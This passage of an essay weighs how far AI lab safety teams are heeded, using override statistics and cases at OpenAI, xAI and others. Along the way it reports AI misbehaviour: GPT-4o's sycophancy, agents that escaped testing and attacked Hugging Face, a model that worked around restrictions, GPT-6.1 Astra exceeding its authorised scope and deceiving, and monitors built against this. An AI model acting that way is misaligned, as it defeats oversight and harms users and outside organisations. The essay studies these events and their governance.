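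Reputation can partly replace proof. Crawford and Sobel's adviser speaks only once, but Ana will advise on the next release too, so exaggerating now could reduce her influence later. If her past warnings proved justified, the executives have some reason to believe the next one. But that record takes time to build, because if each model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, she will find one only about once in every twenty models. If the lab repairs the flaw before release, the executives never see the damage it would have done, but they do notice each delay that proves unnecessary.

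A threat to leave can change a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. In the earlier example, the flaw costs 100 and the delay costs 10. If the executives put the chance of a flaw at 8% after hearing Ana's warning, they would still release the model, because the expected cost of release is 8. But if Ana will resign over the release and losing her would cost the company 3, the expected cost rises to 11 and they delay.

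Aghion and Tirole leave quitting out of their basic model because the boss's choice there never makes the subordinate worse off, on average, than having no project at all. They note that quitting matters when the boss's favourite project could seriously harm the subordinate, and an employee who expects a release to cause a disaster would expect that kind of harm. Her threat to quit works only if the executives believe it and would mind losing her. If they regard her as an obstacle, they may be glad if she resigns.

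## Cases in which labs overrode, sidelined or heeded safety staff

Outsiders learn how a lab treated its safety staff only when somebody has a reason to tell them. A company may publish an explanation after users notice a problem. A dismissed employee may want to defend her reputation, or a lawyer may describe an internal argument in a lawsuit because it helps a client. They all choose what to include, so companies tend to write about mistakes they have already corrected, and people who sue them tend to write about warnings the company ignored.

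Most safety advice never becomes public. When a safety researcher asks to delay a model by a month and the lab agrees, neither the researcher nor the chief executive has any reason to explain the delay. A researcher who loses an argument will probably keep quiet too if they want to stay at the lab. Both kinds of case are therefore missing from the public record, and nobody outside can tell which is more common.

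Known cases are a poor guide to how often labs follow their safety staff's advice, because outsiders may hear about followed and rejected advice at different rates. Suppose staff give 100 pieces of advice and labs follow 80. If outsiders hear about one in forty of the pieces followed and one in four of those rejected, they will know of two followed and five rejected, and will think that labs usually ignore their staff. If labs instead follow only 20 but announce half of those, and one in twenty of the rejections leaks out, outsiders will know of ten followed and four rejected, and will think that labs usually listen.

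Most of the cases below happened at OpenAI. It may treat its safety staff worse than other labs do, but more of its internal affairs are also on record, because it has published detailed accounts of its own failures and several American states have investigated or sued it. Staff at a lab with fewer public disputes may be happier, or they may just be less likely to complain publicly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

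On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through.

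Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced employees talk to each model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it.

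The people who decided to launch the update knew about the testers' doubts. OpenAI says it had to choose whether subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It now says launching was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed, writing in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) that the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers.

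The user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to get good ratings should score well on them whether or not it is good for users.

This was an override only in a loose sense. OpenAI describes the testers as experienced model designers, but doesn't say that any of them belonged to a safety team or asked for a delay, or who decided to launch. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't quantify their worry, and an executive who cancelled a launch whenever someone found a model slightly odd would rarely launch anything.

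The testers may have had more effect on OpenAI's release rules than on the update. OpenAI had mostly used its tests for problems such as deception to track progress, and they didn't directly block launches. After the failure, it promised to treat bad behaviour as a possible reason to stop a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It isn't clear that the testers would have brought about this change without the public embarrassment.

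A more serious allegation concerns the original GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched a year earlier. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit about a ChatGPT user whose mental health was deteriorating, alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of safety testing into a week because of competition. If true, this would be a much clearer override, since a named executive overruled people whose job was safety. But it is one side's claim, and OpenAI's admission about the 2025 update doesn't confirm it.

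### Years of warnings about security

In November 2026 Reuters reported (via NDTV) that some OpenAI employees had been worried about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top executives and the board. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

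Warnings about OpenAI's security identified specific weaknesses. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three people said that the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models, and that employees often made changes to these tools that weren't always checked. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about how easily China could infiltrate the company. He gave it to some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into OpenAI's systems and taken details about GPT-4.

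OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its programme finds and addresses risks. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, that the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to the company, the 2023 intruder reached only Slack channels that were open to all employees.

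Later events support some of the warnings better than others. The article followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A hidden recorder doesn't show that the company's code was too easy to read, but according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what employees had feared. The security firm Hacktron AI provided more direct support. It said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

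It is less clear whether the leadership rejected the warnings or acted on them slowly, because Reuters doesn't describe a meeting at which executives turned down a particular proposal. OpenAI hired its current head of information security in October 2024 and has restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. This came years after the first warnings but only a month after Hacktron's break-in and an attack by OpenAI's own agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than the warnings, prompted the move, though the warnings may have helped Sottiaux's engineers decide what to fix first.

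### Computing power for the superalignment team

A lab can also accept its safety researchers' advice in principle but not give them the means to act on it. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, 20% of its computing power over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time about the company's priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

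Leike was in a position to know how much computing power his team had, and part of his complaint could be checked against OpenAI's figures, which the company hasn't published. Florida, which sued OpenAI in June 2026, claims that the company gave the work only 1% to 2% of its computing power, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. The state also says researchers had noted that the work ran on older technology and the least powerful chips.

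If Florida is right, a team that was publicly promised 20% got less than the 3% that Buck Shlegeris imagined for ten worried employees at a careless lab. But the promise covered four years, so a small share in the first year wouldn't by itself have broken it. Leike's statement is better evidence that he and the leadership disagreed about how urgent the work was, which is how he described it.

### What California alleges about internal warnings

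On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which the company's agents had acted without permission. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from their test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.

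If an employee reported the signs and an executive told her to carry on with the tests, the executive overrode her, but if nobody looked at the logs, there was no advice to reject. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later, so on its account the leadership can't have overruled a warning about the attack itself.

OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This is one sign that some employees had seen the danger. If the researchers had asked for better monitoring before July and somebody had refused, that would be an override with serious consequences. But the admission doesn't show when they reached this view, and they may have done so only while investigating the attack.

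California also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Someone at OpenAI knew about them by the time it answered the state's questions, but that doesn't show who knew before the attack or whether anyone had told Altman.

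The suit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. In its own case, Florida alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the state attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety.

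OpenAI says that California is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. It told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously and that, since the attack, it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on any of the claims.

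### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety and alignment employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR when it examined the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also took part in that investigation, and was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing down frontier development so that safety work can catch up. A petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees had made the term popular.

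On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at the company, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They said they had followed OpenAI's working norms at the time, and that the abrupt dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

They had received different explanations. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason given was how he had communicated with METR. He said nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies having done so. Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given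 access to the inbox for recruiting, and said she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the authors also deny rumours that they gave The Information the material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work. They had also heard of an allegation about a memo to the board, but say OpenAI had never raised it with them.

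CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it found, through a thorough investigation, that the three employees it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter.

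Nobody disputes that Wang opened a message that wasn't meant for her, or that talking to outsiders was a large part of Korbak's and Balesni's work. The disagreement is about whether the three went further than OpenAI allowed. Outsiders don't know what information the company thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules it applied. Korbak and his colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. OpenAI says its rules are clear. Both could be right if the general rules were clear but nobody had worked out how they applied to an outside evaluator who needed to see almost everything.

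Motive is harder to establish. Balesni says the reason he was given was a pretext. But OpenAI had just been through a summer of security failures, so it also had an ordinary reason to enforce its information rules more strictly, as some of its own employees had been asking it to do for years. The claim of a pretext would look much stronger if employees who handled information in the same way but hadn't worked with outside safety groups kept their jobs. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

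Whatever the motive, this sidelined the three, because they lost access to the models and their part in the company's discussions. It isn't clear that the leadership had overridden them first. Their letter doesn't describe any safety recommendation that the leadership had rejected, and Balesni understood that senior people supported his work with other companies.

The letter also expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators in November. The fear among former colleagues is much harder to check, since those most afraid to speak are the least likely to tell a reporter. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the dismissals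 drew lawmakers' attention, so the episode may have harmed OpenAI too.

### Cases at other labs

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing xAI and SpaceX in California, according to a law firm's summary of his case, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and later led work on the research tools that it used to develop its chatbot, Grok. He alleges that he became a prominent advocate for safety inside the company and that xAI fired him for raising concerns about dangerous outputs.

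If Kim is right, xAI sidelined him because of his warnings. No one has established that warnings were the reason for the three dismissals at OpenAI. But this is Kim's own account in a lawsuit, and he filed it days before SpaceX's stock-market launch, when the companies had a strong reason to avoid bad publicity. To judge it, a court would need to know what he reported, who read it, and why the company dismissed him.

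According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems broke into places where they shouldn't have been. These incidents show that labs other than OpenAI can lose control of their agents, but they don't show how those labs treat their staff.

At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah's safety team can recommend against a launch, but outsiders don't know how often its advice has changed one. If the team is as effective as Shah hopes, most of its successes will be small changes that the company makes before anyone outside sees the model.

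### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a new model because it behaved in ways that tests before deployment hadn't caught. OpenAI had let some employees use the model, which could work on its own for very long periods, in the first half of 2026. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. It could also reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

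During the pause, staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. They also built a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can stop it. They then put the model back into a few of the situations where it had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and said in July that it had since seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

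OpenAI doesn't say who reported the failures, who approved the pause, or whether anybody objected, so outsiders can't tell how much persuading the staff had to do.

OpenAI said in its 20 July account that it had restored access several weeks earlier, so it must have paused the model before the Hugging Face attack in mid-July. Outside pressure over the attack therefore can't explain the pause, and the public didn't know about the model's own failures. Pressure could have influenced the decision to publish, since a company that expects questions about its agents may want to show that it can handle them.

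The most likely explanation is that staff and leadership wanted the same thing. The pause caused relatively little disruption, because only a limited number of employees were using the model and OpenAI hadn't yet offered it to customers. A model that gets around restrictions on the company's own systems also endangers the company, whatever its executives think about catastrophic risk. Staff also had records of what the model had done, so nobody had to rely on impressions.

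OpenAI didn't apply the lesson across the company fast enough. The pause applied to employees' use of one model, and a few weeks after it ended, other OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If California is right about the warning signs in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI was watching its agents carefully in one part of the company while missing or ignoring trouble in another.

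### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. ITPro gives the same reason. OpenAI's leadership clearly knew about the test results and decided in line with them.

This decision probably cost OpenAI much more than the pause did, because a public release brings in customers and revenue, and competitors were releasing new models that month. It is therefore better evidence than the pause that something outweighed the company's wish to launch, though there are several possible explanations for what that was.

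Staff had influence in at least one sense, because the leadership couldn't have acted on the test results without someone to run the tests. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies also signed an open letter calling for slower development, so a chief executive who released a model that had failed its tests would have risked a conflict with many of the people he needed to build the next one.

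Governments were also pressing OpenAI. By August a coalition of 15 states was demanding information about the attack, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates it to October. Even executives who thought their employees were exaggerating had a strong reason to avoid another accident at such a time.

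Those executives may also have been worried themselves. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in stopping misaligned behaviour. It also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised.

Public information is not enough to distinguish these explanations, partly because outside pressure can give a tester more influence inside a lab. The record of the Safety Advisory Group's advice would help, especially if it showed whether Altman had wanted to launch the model before he received that advice.

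### The cases side by side

| Case | What staff knew or said | Whether leaders knew | What the lab did | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o update, OpenAI, 2025** (loose override) | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Launched it, withdrew it within days and called the launch a mistake | Who decided, and whether any tester asked for a delay |
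| **Security warnings, OpenAI, from before late 2022** (override or slow response) | Too many people could see sensitive work | Yes, according to Reuters' sources | Tightened controls over several years, with a large effort in August 2026 | Whether leaders rejected specific proposals |
| **Superalignment team, OpenAI, 2023–24** (dispute over resources) | Leike said his team lacked computing power | Yes, according to Leike | Promised 20% over four years; Florida alleges 1–2% | How much the team received |
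| **Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, 2026** (alleged) | California alleges that there were signs of escaped agents | Unknown | Continued testing | Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them |
| **Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026** (sidelining) | They worked on monitoring, safety cases and the attack | Yes, they say senior people knew of Balesni's outside work | Dismissed them for mishandling information | What they did wrong, if anything, and the company's motive |
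| **Devin Kim, xAI** (alleged sidelining) | He says he raised concerns about dangerous outputs | Yes, if his account is right | Dismissed him | Whether his warnings were the reason |
| **Long-horizon model, OpenAI, 2026** (heeded) | The model worked around restrictions | Yes | Paused access, added safeguards and restored limited use | Who proposed the pause and whether anyone objected |
| **GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, 2026** (heeded) | Tests showed that the model exceeded its authorised scope | Yes | Shelved the public release | How much staff, governments and the leadership's own view each contributed |

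## What an override implies for the influence argument

A safety team can lose one argument with the chief executive and win most of the others, so a single override doesn't show that the team is powerless, though it does make that more likely. To illustrate how much, suppose an influential team loses 30% of its disputes with the leadership and a powerless team loses 90%. (Even a powerless team sometimes gets its way, when the leadership changes its mind for some other reason.) An observer who knows nothing about Ana's team would start by considering it equally likely to be influential or powerless.

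### Counting overrides

He then sees the leadership overrule Ana's team once. Out of 100 teams of each kind, 30 influential teams and 90 powerless teams would lose a given dispute, so the chance that Ana's team is powerless is 90 out of 120, or 75%. A second override raises that chance to 90% and a third to about 96%, because each override triples the odds.

A win is stronger evidence than a loss, so anyone who counts only overrides leaves out the more informative cases. The influential team wins 70% of its disputes and the powerless team 10%, so each win divides the odds that a team is powerless by seven. A single win would have lowered that chance from 50% to 12.5%, and a team with one loss and one win has only a 30% chance of being powerless.

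A decision that pleases the safety team is a win only if the team had to persuade someone. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The decision was a win for Jain's staff if they talked the leadership out of a launch it wanted, but not if everyone read the results and agreed.

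The 96% figure also assumes that the three disputes are independent. A chief executive who has promised investors an October launch may refuse three requests for delay for the same reason, and those refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A team's power can also change, so overrides from before the Hugging Face attack may be a poor guide to how OpenAI's leadership treats warnings now.

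Nobody has published real override rates for a lab, but researchers have counted how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes against its advisory committees, panels of outside experts whose votes don't bind the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted against approving a new drug 66 times, and the FDA approved eight of those drugs (12%) within a year. Excluding votes that a later vote had replaced, it had approved 20 out of 60 by November 2022. Some of the later approvals may have followed new evidence, so they weren't necessarily overrides.

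The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes overall, but this doesn't prove that the committees were influential. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have convinced the agency or may have predicted what it was going to do anyway. The agency may also have set up committees in a way that favoured the answer it wanted. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, though the rate of agreement stayed about the same. Similarly, a lab could sideline its safety team by rarely asking for its advice, and a count of overrides wouldn't reveal this because the lab would have little advice to overrule.

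### What outsiders hear

The FDA's committees normally meet in public, so anyone can count the votes. At a lab, outsiders usually hear about an override only if somebody leaks it. Suppose Ana's team has ten disputes, each override has a 20% chance of leaking, and nobody leaks the wins. Each dispute then has a 6% chance of producing a leaked override if the team is influential and an 18% chance if it is powerless. Over ten disputes, the chance that outsiders hear of at least one override is about 46% for an influential team and 86% for a powerless one. Hearing of at least one override therefore raises the probability that the team is powerless to only about 65%, whereas seeing a single override directly raises it to 75%.

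The chance that the team is powerless also depends on the number of leaks. If exactly one override has leaked, the chance is 47%, slightly lower than at the start, because a powerless team would have had nearly two leaks on average. If three have leaked, it is 91%. At a large lab with fifty disputes, at least one leak is very likely for either kind of team, so an outsider learns almost nothing from hearing that the lab has overruled its safety staff at least once.

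These results assume that staff on every kind of team are equally willing to talk. That may not be true if Tomek Korbak is right that OpenAI's dismissals frightened his former colleagues. Labs also control what employees say openly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish, and that communications teams can block research that might alarm the public.

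Suppose fear cuts the chance of a leak to 5% at the lab with the powerless team, while it stays at 20% at the lab with the influential team. Outsiders then hear of at least one override 37% of the time if the team is powerless and 46% if it is influential. In that case, a leaked override is weak evidence that the team has influence, since its members feel free to complain.

Leaks about unhappy employees are even harder to interpret. Mills (2026) reported employees' fears about safety in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, but a worried employee hasn't necessarily had her advice rejected, and her colleagues may disagree with her. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarises the same reporting, says that some insiders think the problems are fixable while others want training to stop. Whichever group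 the executives side with, the other group can truthfully say it was overruled.

### Why insiders can judge better, and why they may not

Ana sees all ten disputes. If her team loses four and wins six, the chance that it is powerless falls below 0.1%, while an outsider who knows only that some override has leaked still puts it at 65%. The example overstates how certain Ana should be, because real teams aren't all one of two kinds. But she has evidence that outsiders lack. She may know what the chief executive intended before he heard from her, whether he asked sensible questions, and how many small requests he granted without argument.

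She also has reasons to overestimate her influence, because believing in it lets her keep her salary, shares and colleagues with a clear conscience. She may credit herself with a delay that the chief executive had already decided on, or remember a dispute she lost as minor.

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues for working at frontier AI labs. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky's wife is a cofounder and the president of Anthropic. This gives him a large financial stake in its success and means people can't see him as independent, wherever he works. He may be right about the job, but his confidence alone doesn't show that he is.

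People who have left can be biased too, because someone who has just given up a senior job has a motive to believe staying was useless. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier model releases, resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company wasn't careful enough. According to Voice of Sikkim, Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

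### Three readings of an override

The chief executive may have overruled the team after weighing its advice, or without really considering it, or he may have accepted the advice in principle and dropped it later under commercial pressure. Each possibility leads to a different prediction about the next dispute.

If he weighed the advice, he should be able to repeat Ana's argument and say what would have changed his mind. In that case, she may win the next dispute with better evidence or a smaller request. Sometimes he will have been right to overrule her. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, a former adviser to President Lyndon Johnson writes that Johnson could be very good at international politics, often better than many of his more expert advisers.

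If the chief executive never considered the advice, better evidence won't help. Reinstein (2018), in a dissertation on intelligence analysis during the Vietnam War, argues that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson and most of their top advisers used such analysis to confirm what they already believed and filtered out reports suggesting that the United States couldn't win. An adviser to leaders like these will probably lose the next dispute too, unless she recommends what they already want. The outlook is better if the warning never reached the leaders, as happened before the Challenger launch, because someone else may be able to deliver the next one.

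If he accepted the advice and then dropped it, Ana will probably persuade him at the next meeting too. He will drop her advice again some weeks later, when a competitor releases a model or the computing power she was promised goes to a product. The recommendations he drops are likely to be the expensive ones, especially near a deadline. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic's post about the labs, gives several examples of companies that shifted under competitive pressure, including DeepMind's merger with Google Brain to do research it could commercialise. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company may hold back releases even when this is costly. Outsiders can check that claim only when holding back a model would cost the company something.

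It can be hard to tell these possibilities apart. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed.

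At least two people had warned of the danger before the attack, and somebody had read their emails, despite the word "ignored" in the headline. The executives may have judged the risk to be small, or they may have thought only about the schedule. It would help to know whether anyone asked the employees how likely an escape was or what better monitoring would cost.

Knowing whether the leadership weighed the advice can reverse the conclusion from an override. Suppose the influential team loses 30% of the time, 25% after the leadership weighed its advice and 5% when it didn't. For the powerless team, the figures are 15% and 75%. An override after consideration then lowers the chance that the team is powerless from 50% to 37.5%, while an override without consideration raises it to about 94%.

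### Arguments for staying after an override

Defenders of lab jobs can reply that everyone loses some disputes. In the example, even an influential team has a 97% chance of losing at least one of ten disputes, so an employee who resigned after her first defeat would almost certainly leave a job in which she had influence.

Small decisions can also add up. According to Wiblin, Karnofsky lists 39 projects he would like to see happen, and the number of such easy improvements was one reason he joined Anthropic. The dismissed OpenAI researchers seem to have had modest successes of this kind, judging by Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack, while a vice president wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on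 the team that worked with METR. His colleague Mikita Balesni proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people, and discussed this with a board member and a senior executive. OpenAI's research leaders later said that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

It isn't clear how much of this happened because of Korbak and Balesni, and small successes don't necessarily make up for a large defeat. If Ana wins twenty improvements worth 1 unit each but loses a dispute over a launch that does 100 units of damage, she has still made things 20 units better than they would have been without her. She can fairly say her job was useful, but not that the lab is safe. Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but still concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

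Defenders also say that the lab would be worse without its safety staff. One reader of Holly Elmore's post *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* asked her whether their replacements might make things worse. She answered that almost nothing would change, because the companies follow their own agenda whoever fills those roles. Her answer is at least consistent, because if safety staff can't change any decision, their absence can't make decisions worse. Anyone who says the lab would be worse without them is claiming that they have influence, and needs evidence for that claim.

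### Arguments that staying does harm

Critics object that safety staff make a lab look more responsible than it is. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. Elmore adds in the comments on her post that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, believed OpenAI and Anthropic were on their side partly because both had safety teams.

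The FDA also gains credibility from its advisers. Daval and colleagues note that it cites supportive votes in its public statements. But because the votes are public, going against them can damage that credibility, as it did when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite a nearly unanimous vote against the drug. A lab that overrules its safety team privately can still advertise the team. The objection is therefore strongest where staff can't tell anyone they were overruled.

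Another criticism is that people soften their advice to keep their access. Thomson (1968) describes this from experience, having worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. He wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* for The Atlantic to explain how able, well-meaning officials had produced a disastrous war.

Thomson calls one of the causes the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset was his reputation for being effective, and he could damage it by opposing the mainstream too often. So he gave way on one issue to be useful on a later one. He didn't resign for the same reason, since by staying he might still prevent a few bad things. Thomson saw this in younger officials and also in senior men whose wealth and place in history were already secure.

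Colleagues made the officials who did speak up feel comfortable. George Ball, an Undersecretary of State, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam, and the others asked him to make his case from time to time. Thomson assumes that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given the opposing view a full hearing. The escalation continued. Thomson's own superior at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that this gave him a considerable sense of dignity and acceptance.

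The White House also used its doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who also had serious doubts about the war, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for it. Thomson himself had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

This is one participant's account, and Thomson concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. A safety researcher is also freer than Ball in some ways, since she can often find similar work elsewhere. But the essay shows why a lively internal debate is weak evidence of influence. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI's research leaders say safety debates happen there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical", and Ball's colleagues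 could have said something similar about their own debates.

Self-censorship also distorts the count of wins and losses. Suppose Ana has ten objections but raises only the four mildest, and the leadership accepts three. She has lost 25% of her disputes, which looks like the record of an influential team, but the leadership has never heard her six most serious objections.

### What an employee could record in advance

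Ana can find out more about her influence if she writes down her expectations before each dispute, when she can't yet adjust them to fit the result. A useful record would include:

1. what the leadership plans to do, and how she knows;
2. what she will recommend, and how much she thinks it matters;
3. the probability that the lab would do it even if she said nothing;
4. what would count as success, such as a changed launch date or a monitor in use by March;
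5. any advice she has decided not to give, and why.

Afterwards she adds the decision, the reasons she heard for it, and whether the lab carried it out by the date she set. The reasons help her tell whether anyone weighed her advice, and she can see from the later check whether the lab dropped a promise. She should keep confidential details out of any copy that leaves the company's systems.

The probabilities give her a rough measure of her counterfactual influence. Suppose she enters ten disputes and each time estimates a 20% chance that the lab would choose the safer option without her. If she has no influence, she expects two safer decisions. If the lab makes five, she may have changed about three. Without her influence, five or more would occur only about 3% of the time, provided her forecasts were right and the disputes were independent.

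Her forecasts may well be wrong, so she should also make them for similar decisions she has no part in. If she again predicts two safer decisions out of ten and the lab again makes five, she was too pessimistic about the lab, and she has no evidence that she changed anything.

She should also decide at the start what result would make her stop counting influence as a reason to stay, such as being unable to name one important decision she probably changed in two years. A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that lab employees publicly commit to "yellow lines", where they would seriously consider reversing course, and "red lines", where they definitely would. A friend outside the lab who has no shares in it could hold her to these commitments.

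## What an override implies for the knowledge argument

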